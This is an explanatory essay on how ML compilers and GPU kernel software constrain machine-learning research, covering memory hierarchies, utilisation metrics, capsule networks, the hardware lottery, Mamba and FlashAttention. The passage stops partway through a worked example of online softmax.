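# Compilers and kernel software as a limit on the pace of machine-learning progress

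## How software connects a model to a chip, and how it can slow research

Machine-learning compilers and kernel libraries turn a model written in a high-level language, usually Python, into programs that an accelerator can run. An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of machine learning, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) from Nvidia or AMD, or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). A kernel is a small program that runs one operation on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication. Training or running a model always depends on this software, so slow software makes experiments slower and training runs more expensive. It is harder to say how much this holds back the field, because that depends on how much of the running time better software could affect, and on how much a speedup matters when computing power is growing several-fold a year.

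### From a line of Python to the chip

The line `torch.softmax(q @ k.T, dim=-1)` uses PyTorch, a widely used framework (a library for defining and training models). The `@` multiplies two matrices to produce a grid of scores. Softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by exponentiating every score and dividing each result by the row's total. Both operations are central to attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token (a word or piece of a word) to the others.

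By default, PyTorch runs eagerly, meaning one operation at a time. *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* (He, 2022) describes the steps. Python looks up which function an operator symbol stands for. PyTorch checks the number format, the device and whether training will need gradients, then picks a matching kernel and launches it on the GPU. For matrix multiplication, the kernel comes from cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of hand-tuned linear algebra kernels. Softmax runs in a separate kernel.

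These lookups take time. In He's test, PyTorch ran about 280,000 tiny operations a second, or one every 3.6 microseconds, and an Nvidia A100 GPU could do more than a billion calculations in that time. The delay mostly disappears for large models, because the main processor queues kernels while the GPU is still running earlier ones. It returns when the operations are too small to keep the GPU busy.

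The library is faster for some inputs than for others. *Why are CUDA kernels hard to optimize?* (CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs) reports tests of matrix multiplication on eight GPU models from three vendors. At some matrix sizes, the multiplication ran near the theoretical peak speed, but at sizes right beside them it ran at half that peak or less. Such a sharp loss of speed, where a computation matches no well-tuned kernel, is called a performance cliff.

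A machine-learning compiler instead captures the whole sequence of operations as a graph before anything runs, and can then join neighbouring operations into one kernel, which is called fusion. But *Flashlight* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, handles the matrix multiplication separately. It passes the multiplication to a vendor library or fills in a pre-written template, and generates fresh code only for the rest. This keeps the multiplication fast, but it also creates what the paper calls a "fusion boundary": the compiler can attach simple element-by-element work to the multiplication, but not a softmax. The line of Python therefore still becomes at least two kernels, and the chip writes the grid of scores to memory and reads it back between them.

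### Why the trip to memory matters

An accelerator has several levels of memory, and the roomy ones are slow. Hazy Research (2024), a Stanford group that writes GPU kernels, gives these figures for Nvidia's H100:

| Level | Size | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 80 GB | about 3 TB/s |
| L2 cache, shared by the whole chip | 50 MB | about 12 TB/s |
| Shared memory, inside each of 132 processors | up to 227 KB each | about 33 TB/s together |
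| Registers, inside each of 132 processors | 256 KB each | feed the arithmetic units directly |

Arithmetic speed is just as uneven. The H100's tensor cores, circuits that only multiply small matrices, perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. When the tensor cores are idle, the chip runs at most at about 6% of its rated speed.

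Whether an operation can keep a chip's arithmetic units busy depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations it does for each byte it moves. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers at Google DeepMind, derives the intensity needed by dividing the chip's peak arithmetic rate by its memory bandwidth, which gives roughly 300 operations per byte for an H100. An operation above this threshold is compute-bound, meaning faster arithmetic would speed it up, while one below it is memory-bound, meaning the arithmetic units wait for data. When a model multiplies a batch of tokens by a large matrix of weights, the intensity is roughly the number of tokens in the batch, so a batch of several hundred makes the work compute-bound. Softmax does only a few calculations per number, so it is memory-bound at any size.

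Suppose the line of Python above covers 8,192 tokens, each with a vector of 128 16-bit numbers. The grid of scores then has 67 million entries and fills 134 MB, far too much for the L2 cache. At the H100's rated speeds, the multiplication needs about 17 microseconds of tensor-core time, but writing out the grid takes about 40. The softmax kernel then reads the grid and writes it again, which takes about 80 more. The two operations together need at least 120 microseconds, and the tensor cores are in use for about 17 of them.

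A fused kernel would compute the scores in small tiles, finish the softmax on the chip and write the grid once, which would take at least about 41 microseconds. But softmax needs the total of a whole row before it can finish any entry, and a tile holds only part of a row. Solving this requires rearranging the mathematics as well as the loops. FlashAttention, a hand-written kernel from 2022, does this for standard attention, and You and colleagues built their system because existing compilers could not do it automatically.

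Machine-learning compilers had little to improve before Nvidia introduced tensor cores in 2017. According to the talk *Building Machine Learning Systems for a Trillion Trillion Floating Point Operations*, matrix multiplications used to take 90% or more of the running time, and the vendor's library handled those. Tensor cores made matrix multiplication about ten times faster and left everything else as it was. If multiplication takes 90 seconds of a 100-second run and shrinks to 9, the other 10 seconds become more than half of the run. The talk credits this change for most of the rise of machine-learning compilers.

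### What utilisation measures

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a program achieves. For a whole training run the usual form is model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, where a FLOP is one calculation on decimal numbers. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, give the definition:

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{FLOPs needed per token}}{\text{peak FLOPs per second}}$$

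The model's design determines the FLOPs needed per token. A common approximation is six FLOPs for every parameter the model uses, plus a term for attention. This count excludes work that the program repeats but the model's design does not require.

MFU is easy to confuse with the "GPU utilisation" that monitoring tools display, which is only the fraction of time that a kernel is running. Enskat and Wiesner measured both on six GPUs. With one training example at a time, MFU was around 1%, while Nvidia's tools showed GPU utilisation of 40–55%. With 128 examples, MFU rose to 28–44% and GPU utilisation to nearly 90%. For an AMD chip in the same tests, the displayed utilisation was 100% throughout.

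Utilization figures also depend on which peak speed is used as the denominator. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a training run that achieved 558 trillion operations a second on each H100. That is 56% of Nvidia's stated peak of 989 trillion, but 70% of 794.5 trillion, an estimate of the most that a real matrix multiplication can reach on the chip. The peak also varies with the number format, because chips run faster on shorter numbers. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) trains with 4-bit numbers but divides its training speed by the chip's 16-bit peak. The result is fair for comparing training speeds, but it does not show how busy the 4-bit circuits were.

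### Three ways software can constrain progress

Most directly, software can waste computing power on methods that already work. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a language model with 501 billion parameters on 6,144 GPUs. One routine operation, which rescales numbers between layers, used a kernel that occupied too many of each GPU's processors, so the kernels that exchange data between GPUs had to wait for free ones. Switching to a kernel from another Nvidia library, cuDNN, cut the time of each training step by 10%, with the same model on the same chips. Spending more on GPUs can make up for a loss like this. With the old kernel, Reflection would have needed about 11% more of them to train at the same pace.

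Money helps less when software makes a new idea too slow to test. Pete Warden's *Why are ML Compilers so Hard?* (2021), which draws on his ten years of building software to run models, puts the practical limit at around a week per training run, because with longer runs a researcher cannot try enough prototypes to make progress. A researcher whose new layer fits no tuned kernel must write one in CUDA or accept slow runs. Compilers were little help in 2021 because TensorFlow, Google's framework, had more than 2,000 operations, researchers kept inventing more, and most compilers supported only some of them.

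Four years later, You et al. describe much the same problem for attention. A new variant needs considerable engineering or stays on slow, unfused code, which they argue hinders adoption. The claim is plausible, but they measure speed rather than adoption. One of their own test cases is evidence against it. AlphaFold, DeepMind's model of protein structure, succeeded even though it uses a form of attention that the standard kernels do not support.

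In a milder case, designers stay close to the kernels they have. Early versions of Reflection's model used attention vectors of 256 numbers. During the move to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the team found that FlashAttention-4 had a correctness bug at that size. They switched to 128, which more kernels support, and saw no loss of quality in their experiments. The constraint did little harm here, but teams can't count on finding an equally good alternative for every design.

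The same episode is a small example of software delaying the use of new chips. Old kernels may run on a new chip without using its new features. The H100 came with new instructions for feeding its tensor cores, and Hazy Research found that without them a program reaches at most about 63% of the chip's peak. Learning to use them was slow, partly because Nvidia's documentation of one memory layout was wrong. The group estimates that it lost three weeks to one misleading diagram. Library developers face this work with every new GPU family, and according to *Why are CUDA kernels hard to optimize?* they give the least attention to operations that few customers use. An unusual model may need those operations.

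### Why low utilisation does not prove a bottleneck

A bottleneck is an input whose improvement would speed up the whole. An input can take up much of the running time without being a bottleneck. *Coz* (Curtsinger and Berger, 2015), a paper on tools for finding slow code, gives the example of a loading animation that plays during a download. The animation runs for as long as the download does, but making it faster would save no time. Curtsinger and Berger also built a program that runs two jobs at once, one taking 6.7 seconds and the other 6.4. An ordinary profile shows each job taking about half of the total time. Yet removing the longer job would speed up the program by only 4.5%, because the other still has to finish. Speeding up the shorter job would save no time.

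Large training runs have many such overlaps because GPUs calculate and exchange data at the same time. A low MFU means that the tensor cores did less than they could have, but it does not identify the cause. Some of the gap cannot be recovered; How To Scale Your Model puts the usual ceiling for an H100 at 80–85% of the advertised peak. Some comes from memory-bound work that the model needs, and some from the network between chips.

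MFU leaves out lost time. Reflection's run reached an MFU of 21% in steady operation, but only 77% of its 21.9 days went on training steps that counted towards the final model. The run broke down and recovered 103 times, and the cluster spent 1.7 days on other work. For the last fifth of the steps, the team changed its alert thresholds and how often it saved its progress, improved its detection of faulty hardware, and made other infrastructure fixes. The productive share of the time rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, which gave 26% more useful training time per day, more than twice the gain from the kernel swap.

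If a research group is short of good data or ideas worth testing, doubling the speed of its GPUs would speed up its results only slightly.

### Two measures of what a speedup is worth

Amdahl's ratio, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, converts the speedup of single operations into time saved on the whole. If an operation takes a share $s$ of the running time and becomes $\sigma$ times as fast, then

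$$\text{time saved} = \sum s\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

where the sum runs over all the operations that improved. Take a kernel that becomes 1.25 times as fast, which removes a fifth of its own running time. If it accounted for 4% of the total, the program saves 0.8%. If it accounted for 40%, the program saves 8% and runs 1.09 times as fast overall. An infinitely fast kernel could save no more than its share $s$. The ceiling on what new kernels can do is therefore the addressable fraction, the share of running time spent in operations that they could plausibly speed up.

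AlphaFold shows how much the speedup of one operation can exceed the speedup of the whole model. You et al. made its specialized attention more than five times as fast, but the time the whole model took to produce an answer fell by only 6% to 9%. By Amdahl's law, that attention had been taking roughly a tenth of the running time.

The ratio assumes that operations run one after another without interfering with each other. When they overlap, the ratio can mislead in either direction. It overstates the gain in Curtsinger and Berger's program. It would probably understate the gain from Reflection's kernel swap, because part of the benefit went to other kernels that no longer had to wait. A measurement of the whole program is better evidence than the ratio. Both cover only operations that ran, so neither counts experiments that nobody ran because they would have been too slow.

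The other measure, months of compute growth, compares a speedup with what would have happened anyway. If the computing power behind the largest training runs multiplies by $g$ each year, growth alone delivers a given speedup after

$$\text{months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln(\text{speedup})}{\ln(g)}$$

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4× to 6×). Its estimate for AI models of all kinds since 2010 is 4.4× a year. All conversions from here on use $g = 5$, and the other columns show how much the results depend on that choice.

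| Speedup of all compute | $g = 4$ | $g = 5$ | $g = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01× | 2.6 days | 2.3 days | 2.0 days |
| 1.2× | 1.6 months | 1.4 months | 1.2 months |
| 2× | 6.0 months | 5.2 months | 4.6 months |

The kernel that ran 1.25 times as fast thus saves about two days if it took 4% of the running time, and about 19 days if it took 40%.

A software speedup equals more months of growth when it is compared with something that grows more slowly than training compute. For example, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by 2.5× a year, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate doubling the speed of software equals nine months of growth. Training compute is a better comparison for questions about frontier models, but its growth reflects longer runs and bigger budgets as well as better chips, and it could slow down. The same software gain would then equal more months than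 it does today.

The conversion also assumes that the gain applies to all compute. Reflection's 10% cut in step time converts to about 24 days, but the company measured it only in pretraining, the first and longest phase of learning from text, and only on its own setup. The figure would be smaller across all of Reflection's computing, which includes later training stages and serving the model to users, unless the same fault was slowing those too. It would be close to zero for the whole industry, because other developers do not necessarily use the kernel that caused the slowdown.

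## Capsule networks: an idea that existing kernels did not fit

In 2017, Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, built capsule networks for image recognition as an alternative to convolutional networks, the standard image models of the time. Capsule networks ran badly on accelerators because no tuned kernel matched their main operations. Two other Google researchers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, tried to make them fast, and their difficulties led them to argue that machine-learning software was discouraging new ideas in general. Capsules have been the usual example for that claim ever since, but the example is disputed because they may have failed for reasons that have little to do with speed.

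### What a capsule layer computes

An ordinary convolutional layer slides small filters over an image. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the filter by learned weights and adds up the results to get one number for how strongly a feature, such as an edge, is present. A capsule outputs a vector instead. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) explains that the vector's length represents the probability that an object or part is in the image, and its direction represents properties such as position and size. Researchers hoped that a network would assemble parts into whole objects and still recognise an object from a new angle, since a change of viewpoint would turn the vectors without shortening them.

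Every capsule $i$ in one layer casts a "vote" for every capsule $j$ in the next, by multiplying its own vector $u_i$ by a learned matrix $W_{ij}$. The upper capsule adds up the votes it receives, each with a weight $c_{ij}$:

$$\hat{u}_{ij} = W_{ij}\,u_i \qquad\qquad v_j = g\Big(\sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat{u}_{ij}\Big)$$

The function $g$, called squashing, shrinks the result to a length below 1 and keeps its direction. The network works out the weights $c_{ij}$ afresh for every image, in a loop called routing by agreement. It turns a table of scores $b_{ij}$ into weights with a softmax, computes the upper capsules $v_j$, and then raises the score of each vote that pointed the same way as the outcome:

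$$b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + \hat{u}_{ij}\cdot v_j$$

Capsule networks typically use three rounds of routing. A convolutional capsule layer computes votes at each position of a sliding filter, so it replaces each single multiplication in an ordinary convolution with a small matrix product.

*Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, by two Princeton students (Nair and Jiang, 2018), describes where the layers of a capsule network did not fit Nvidia's libraries. The capsule convolution has an extra dimension for the entries of each vector, so it fits none of cuDNN's convolution templates. Squashing works on whole vectors, unlike the usual activation functions, which work on single numbers. The softmax runs along a dimension in the middle of the array, and the code has to keep transposing arrays between steps.

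The capsule network for recognising handwritten digits was tiny, with 1,152 lower capsules of 8 numbers each and 10 upper capsules of 16. Even so, the votes for a batch of 100 images fill 74 MB at 32 bits per number. Weighting and summing them takes one multiplication and one addition per number, or half an operation per byte, so the step is heavily memory-bound. Software that runs each step as a separate kernel has to fetch the votes from main memory repeatedly in every routing round.

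### Less arithmetic, longer running time

According to the survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022), Barham and Isard's capsule model needed about a quarter of the arithmetic of their convolutional network and had a sixteenth of the parameters, but it ran slower and ran out of memory.

Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, found that ordinary processors handled the capsule operation reasonably well but accelerators did not, so they turned to two compilers that generate kernels from a formula, Tensor Comprehensions and PlaidML. Facebook (2018) had released Tensor Comprehensions hoping to cut the time needed to produce a fast kernel from days or weeks to minutes. A researcher writes the operation in mathematical notation, and the system searches for a fast kernel by timing a population of candidates on the GPU, keeping the best and recombining their settings.

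Tensor Comprehensions took about 17 minutes to find a version of the capsule kernel that beat a hand-tuned one in CUDA, but after an hour's search its code for an ordinary two-dimensional convolution was still eight times too slow. The ordinary convolution is the harder test because engineers had spent years tuning it and knew how fast it could run. Nobody had put that kind of effort into a capsule kernel, so beating the CUDA version does not show that the generated code came close to the chip's limits.

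Seventeen minutes of searching also produced only one kernel, tuned for one set of array sizes. At that rate, a model with 20 unusual kernels would need almost six hours of searching each time a researcher changed its dimensions.

Barham and Isard got the best speed by giving up on custom kernels and rearranging the data so that the capsule operation became a series of operations that TensorFlow and PyTorch already supported. This workaround copied and wrote to memory about a hundred times as much data as the computation needed, which largely explains how a model with a quarter of the arithmetic could be slower.

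An eightfold slowdown across a whole training run would cancel 15.5 months of growth in training compute. That figure understates the disadvantage when two designs are competing. Faster chips and bigger budgets also help convolutional networks, so a researcher who waited 15 months would have found capsules just as far behind.

Nair and Jiang measured the speed of the whole program, which Barham and Isard's single-kernel tests leave out. They started from the most popular PyTorch version of capsule networks on GitHub and ran it on a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer GPU. The times are in seconds per batch of 100 images; inference means running the network without training it.

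| Version | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Popular implementation | 0.203 | 0.092 |
| Three operations rewritten in ordinary PyTorch | 0.093 | 0.032 |
| Kernels from Tensor Comprehensions added | not usable | 0.024 |

The rewrites alone cut training time by 54% without any new kernels, a gain equivalent to just under six months of compute growth. One replaced eight separate convolutions with a single larger one, and another removed unnecessary transposes around the softmax. Much of the slowness of capsule networks in practice therefore came from inefficient Python code that any patient user could have fixed.

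The generated kernels then cut inference time by a further quarter, mostly through fusion. A kernel that combined squashing and transposing was 6.7 times as fast as the separate steps. The compiler was less useful for training, where a researcher trying out a new architecture spends most of the computing time. The difficulty was that training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. For the weighted sum of votes, the generated kernel was five times as fast as PyTorch on the forward pass, but eight times slower once the backward pass was included. On the capsule convolution itself, the tuner hung.

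*CapsAcc* (2018) describes a chip designed for capsule networks. The chip would run inference six times as fast as a GPU, and the squashing step 172 times as fast, using 2.9 square millimetres of silicon and a fifth of a watt. These figures come from a synthesised design with 8-bit arithmetic, so they don't cleanly measure how much the GPU's software wasted. But it is hard to see how such a small chip could be faster if the GPU had been close to fully used.

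### From large kernels to cautious researchers

Barham and Isard begin their wider argument by noting that scheduling instructions well on an accelerator is very hard, even for a standard convolution. People who write compiler back ends, which produce code for a particular chip, therefore focus on a small number of large, fixed kernels that matter for well-known models.

Each of these kernels requires its data in a particular order in memory, usually the order that is fastest for that kernel alone. Compilers such as Google's XLA and the open-source TVM fixed the layout around the compute-heavy operations and inserted transposes wherever neighbouring operations needed different layouts, rather than searching for the best arrangement across a whole program. The same rigidity makes it harder to experiment with number formats.

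Frameworks then expose the kernels to users as operators, and the operators shape the programming language. Barham and Isard give the example of named dimensions, which would make code easier to read and reuse by letting a programmer refer to "height" or "channel" instead of dimension 2 or 3. Adding named dimensions to a language is painful when its kernels require a fixed order, and back-end developers have little reason to support them while every language still calls fixed-order kernels.

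Finally, machine-learning researchers find that performance drops sharply on computations that "haven't previously been identified as important", so they pick more conventional projects. Systems researchers, meanwhile, keep getting better results on five-year-old benchmarks.

The early steps of the argument rest on how compilers worked in 2019, and the capsule experiments support them. The last step is plausible but has little evidence behind it. Barham and Isard show that pursuing an unusual idea took them a great deal of effort, but they do not count the researchers who gave up or compare abandoned ideas with those that survived.

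### Hooker's hardware lottery

A year later, Sara Hooker, also at Google, discussed capsules as part of a much longer history in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

Her main example is deep learning itself. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had deep convolutional networks and backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks, but they lacked hardware that could do many simple calculations in parallel. GPUs, which were designed for video games, happened to supply it in the 2000s. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs.

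Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers programmed in LISP or Prolog, languages that suit logical rules. Anyone interested in neural networks had to write low-level code until decent tools appeared in the 2000s. Hooker thinks the available software partly explains why rule-based AI stayed popular for so long.

She expects specialised chips to make the problem worse. A new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and it pays off only if its intended use lasts more than three years. Manufacturers will therefore design chips for models that customers already run.

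*First Tragedy, then Parse*, a 2023 essay on the history of language research, argues that research also influences hardware. It recommends that researchers write algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, partly because this creates a market for it. That is sensible advice for a large laboratory, but a doctoral student with one unusual layer to test probably cannot wait for a new chip.

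Hooker herself raises a more serious difficulty, which is that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Neural networks are a convincing example only because they later succeeded. When an idea never succeeds, slow code and fading interest are equally consistent with a good idea that lacked tools and with a bad idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) has this problem when it applies the lottery to language models. It suggests that the field may be neglecting text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several steps, because hardware favours the transformer, the attention-based design behind most language models. That could be true, but the transformer's dominance is not evidence that a better design lost.

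### Did capsules fail on merit?

Mitterreiter and colleagues think capsules would have failed on any hardware. They trained 121 versions of the original design and looked for the hierarchy of parts and wholes that was supposed to be its main advantage, but did not find it.

One network tested by Mitterreiter and colleagues had 16 capsules in each of its first four layers. Routing is meant to send a capsule's output to different capsules in the next layer depending on the image. But in the second and third layers, a capsule effectively used fewer than two of its possible targets, so the route was nearly the same for every image. Many capsules also became inactive, leaving only about six of the 16 active in the fourth layer. Mitterreiter and colleagues attribute this to vanishing gradients, meaning that the signal used to adjust a layer during training becomes so weak that some capsules never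 learn anything.

*Capsule Network Is Not More Robust Than Convolutional Network* (2021) compared the two on three kinds of robustness and found no general advantage for capsules. Mitterreiter and colleagues also cite work from 2019 in which neither adding layers to capsule networks nor routing improved accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, the best capsule model reached 60% accuracy, against about 90% for the best convolutional networks and transformers.

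The ImageNet comparison is the weakest part of this case. The models at 90% had learned from far more images with far more computing power, and a design that is hard to run will do badly when results depend on scale. The routing results are stronger evidence because they come from small networks that researchers could train many times, and a faster kernel would not have corrected the faulty routes.

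Hinton was one of the best-known researchers in the field, capsules attracted a great deal of follow-up work, and at small scale the software did not stop anyone from trying new routing methods. Slow code may still have kept people from looking for a way to fix capsules. But although capsules are good evidence that an unusual operation ran slowly in 2019, they do little to show that this slowness kept a better idea from winning.

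### Mamba and other ideas that got past the cliff

Mamba, an architecture for language models that Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, faced a similar obstacle and had a very different fate. It reads a text from left to right and keeps a running summary of fixed size, called the state. At each token $t$ it updates the state $h$ from the new input $x$ and produces an output $y$:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t \qquad\qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

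Earlier models of this family used the same $A$, $B$ and $C$ at every token, so the whole calculation could be done as one long convolution, which existing libraries can run quickly. Gu and Dao let the update depend on the token, so that the model could keep or discard information according to the input. This made the model better at language, but the calculation could no longer be done as a convolution. A simple PyTorch version would have to write out the state for every token, and the states take many times more memory than the inputs.

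Gu and Dao wrote a kernel that loads the inputs into the chip's fast memory, updates the state there and writes only the outputs back. When training needs the intermediate states again, the kernel recomputes them instead of fetching them. In their tests, the kernel ran 20 to 40 times as fast as a standard PyTorch version of the same step, a bigger gap than the factor of eight in Barham and Isard's convolution test. Nvidia and IBM have since built layers of this family into their own language models.

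Mamba is evidence against a strong form of the lottery, in which poor software support decides an idea's fate. It fits a weaker form quite well, because Dao, the lead author of FlashAttention, was one of the few people who had both the ability to write such a kernel and a reason to. The hardware also partly shaped Mamba's successor. In 2024 Dao and Gu published Mamba-2, which restricts $A_t$ to a single number per step so that most of the work becomes matrix multiplication, the only operation tensor cores perform. Its core layer ran two to eight times as fast as the original.

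Mamba's benefit was also easier to see early on than that of capsules. Mamba matched transformers of similar or larger size on language at a scale that a small team could afford, which made a custom kernel worth writing. Capsules had impressive results mainly on handwritten digits.

Some designs become popular without ever getting a good kernel. EfficientNet, a widely used family of image models from 2019, needs little arithmetic for its accuracy, but Lavin (2024) found that it ran at only 5–8% of an Nvidia A5000's peak speed. His own model, ConvFirst, whose kernels fuse whole blocks of layers, reached 47–55%.

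### What compilers have repaired since 2019

Barham and Isard ended with a wish list that included compilers that quickly produce adequate code and, after a longer search, code that runs close to peak speed. Compilers have since achieved much of the first goal.

Tensor Comprehensions had to run many candidate programs on the GPU. The later compilers Sokoban and Roller, which Zhu (2022) presents in a doctoral thesis, generate a program in seconds. They model the chip as a pipeline that data moves through in tiles and use this model to choose a suitable tiling.

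Triton made custom kernels easier to write by hand. Philippe Tillet, H. T. Kung and David Cox introduced it in 2019, and OpenAI released a much more developed version in 2021. In CUDA, a programmer has to coordinate thousands of threads and decide which thread loads which number. A Triton programmer writes Python-like code for one tile of the output, and the compiler arranges the threads and the fast memory. OpenAI showed a 16-bit matrix multiplication, written in under 25 lines, that matched the speed of cuBLAS. The programmer still has to decide what to fuse and how to divide the work.

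PyTorch's torch.compile, released in 2023, also makes many of those decisions. It writes its fused kernels in Triton and, unlike Tensor Comprehensions, generates the backward pass. In the *PyTorch 2* paper (2024), Jason Ansel and colleagues tested it on more than 180 models. On an A100, it made inference an average of 2.27 times as fast and training an average of 1.41 times as fast.

The training figure is equivalent to about two and a half months of compute growth for someone who had been running plain PyTorch. Large developers had less to gain because they already used hand-written kernels for their most compute-intensive operations.

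A newer result is less favorable to torch.compile, though it comes from a company blog about its own product. CloudRift wrote a small compiler from scratch and tested it on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU from 2025, with 32-bit numbers. Its kernels were on average 1.11 times as fast as plain PyTorch and 1.20 times as fast as torch.compile. If both averages cover the same kernels, torch.compile was about 8% slower than plain PyTorch. Most of the inputs were short, which makes fixed overheads a larger share of the running time. Still, a user cannot infer the speedup for a particular model from an average over 180 others.

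These tools would probably have solved much of the problem for capsules. The routing loop consists of softmaxes, sums and element-by-element steps, the operations that torch.compile fuses best. It now routinely generates the kind of fused kernels that Nair and Jiang had to specify one at a time.

### Why a graph compiler cannot do everything

FlashAttention made standard attention fast, but it was one large kernel, and a researcher who wanted to change the formula inside it again faced a sharp loss of speed without a new kernel. Juechu Dong, Boyuan Feng and colleagues called this a "software lottery" when they presented FlexAttention in 2024. Barham and Isard had made the same complaint about convolution five years earlier.

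FlexAttention lets researchers write a short Python function that changes an attention score based on the positions of the two tokens. A second function can specify which pairs of tokens to skip. The system inserts these functions into a prewritten FlashAttention-style template and compiles the result into one kernel, along with its backward pass. In the PyTorch team's launch tests, the generated kernels ran at about 90% of FlashAttention-2's speed in the forward pass and 85% in the backward pass.

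FlexAttention is deliberately narrower than a graph compiler. Horace He, who worked on both FlexAttention and torch.compile, explained why in a talk on building machine-learning systems. He argued that an optimisation that only usually works is hard to rely on. When the compiler fails to fuse two operations, the program still gives the right answer but runs much more slowly, and the user has to learn how the compiler works to find out why. His argument came from an older debate about compilers that try to convert ordinary loops into parallel instructions. If an optimisation always works, programmers can treat it as part of the language and plan around it. FlexAttention offers this kind of guarantee, because any function that fits its template gets a fused kernel.

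A compiler that only rearranges loops cannot derive the change in the mathematics needed to fuse a softmax. Somebody has to supply the algebraic identity that lets the kernel correct earlier results as new tiles come in, and the compiler must be allowed to produce slightly different rounding.

Once someone has worked out this rewrite by hand, a compiler can apply it widely. Flashlight built it into torch.compile's machinery in 2025 and covers forms of attention that do not fit FlexAttention's template. The range of operations that compilers handle well does grow, but it tends to grow after a person has solved one important case by hand, which does little for researchers who need the next one.

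### How steep the cliff is now

The size of the gap depends mainly on whether someone has already prepared for the computation. The last column below shows how many months of compute growth each gap would equal if it affected all of the running time.

| Computation | Gap in speed | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution after an hour's search, 2019 (Barham and Isard) | 8× | 15.5 |
| AlphaFold's attention before and after Flashlight, 2025 (You and colleagues) | over 5× | over 12 |
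| Matrix multiplication at a bad size next to a good one, vendor libraries | 2× or more | 5.2 or more |
| FlexAttention against FlashAttention-2, 2024 | 1.1–1.2× | 0.8–1.2 |

The slowdown for computations that existing kernels don't fit is now much smaller when a template anticipates the variation, but otherwise it can be nearly as large as it was in 2019. CloudRift's results were similarly uneven within one model. Its compiler was up to 4.7 times as fast as existing software on small sums, attention and some small matrix products, but slower than the hand-tuned libraries on large matrix multiplications.

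Most of a language model's arithmetic happens in those large multiplications, which limits how much faster the model can run when only its other operations are improved. Over a complete transformer block with 128 tokens, CloudRift's compiler was about as fast as PyTorch, although it was faster on single kernels. Attention is likewise a small part of AlphaFold's computation, and speeding it up was equivalent to only two to three weeks of compute growth. A capsule-like model would have much more to gain, because its unusual operations take up most of the run.

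## FlashAttention: rewriting one kernel for each new chip

Few programmers ever tried to find out how fast capsule networks could run. By contrast, nearly every language model uses attention, and since 2022 a group around Tri Dao has repeatedly rewritten one kernel for it, called FlashAttention. The kernel gives the same answer as ordinary attention, apart from rounding, in a fraction of the time. But on each new generation of Nvidia chips, the existing version ran far slower than a redesigned version later did. The four versions so far therefore show how long a chip can be on sale before software uses it well, and how much training time is lost as a result.

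### Why ordinary attention was slow

Attention starts from three matrices with one row per token: queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$. It computes

$$S = QK^\top \qquad P = \text{softmax}(S) \qquad O = PV$$

$S$ is the grid of scores, $P$ holds the softmax weights, and each row of $O$ is a weighted average of the value vectors. For a text of $N$ tokens, $S$ and $P$ have $N^2$ entries each, and standard code writes both to main memory and reads them back.

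In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) compared their kernel with standard attention on an A100, using the dimensions of GPT-2 medium (a language model from 2019) and texts of 1,024 tokens. For a forward and backward pass, standard attention moved 40.3 GB to or from main memory and took 41.7 milliseconds. FlashAttention moved 4.4 GB and took 7.3 milliseconds, although it did 13% more arithmetic. Moving 40.3 GB takes 20 milliseconds even at the A100's top memory speed of 2 TB/s, so faster arithmetic alone could at best have halved standard attention's time.

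Other researchers had tried to reduce the arithmetic by skipping or approximating some of the scores. Many of these methods were no faster in practice, largely because their designers ignored memory traffic. Some were faster than the first FlashAttention on texts of more than about 1,000 tokens, but they gave only approximate answers.

### Computing a softmax in pieces

FlashAttention avoids this traffic by working in tiles small enough for the chip's fast memory and discarding each tile's scores after use. The softmax makes this difficult because it requires the total and the largest score of a whole row. Programs subtract the largest score before exponentiating so that the results don't become too large to represent.

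Maxim Milakov and Natalia Gimelshein, in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (2018), had shown how to find both in one pass. The program keeps a running maximum $m$ and a running total $\ell$, and corrects the total whenever a larger score turns up. FlashAttention applies the same correction to a running output $o$. For each new block of scores $s_j$ with values $v_j$:

$$m' = \max(m,\ \max_j s_j)$$

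$$\ell' = e^{m-m'}\,\ell + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'} \qquad\qquad o' = e^{m-m'}\,o + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}\,v_j$$

After the last block, $o/\ell$ is the finished result.

In this example, a row has the scores 1, 3, 5 and 2, and the values are the single numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40. Using powers of 2 instead of $e$ keeps the figures simple and doesn't change the method.

| | Block 1: scores 1 and 3 | Block 2: scores 5 and 2 |
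|---|---|---|
| Running maximum | 3 | 5 |
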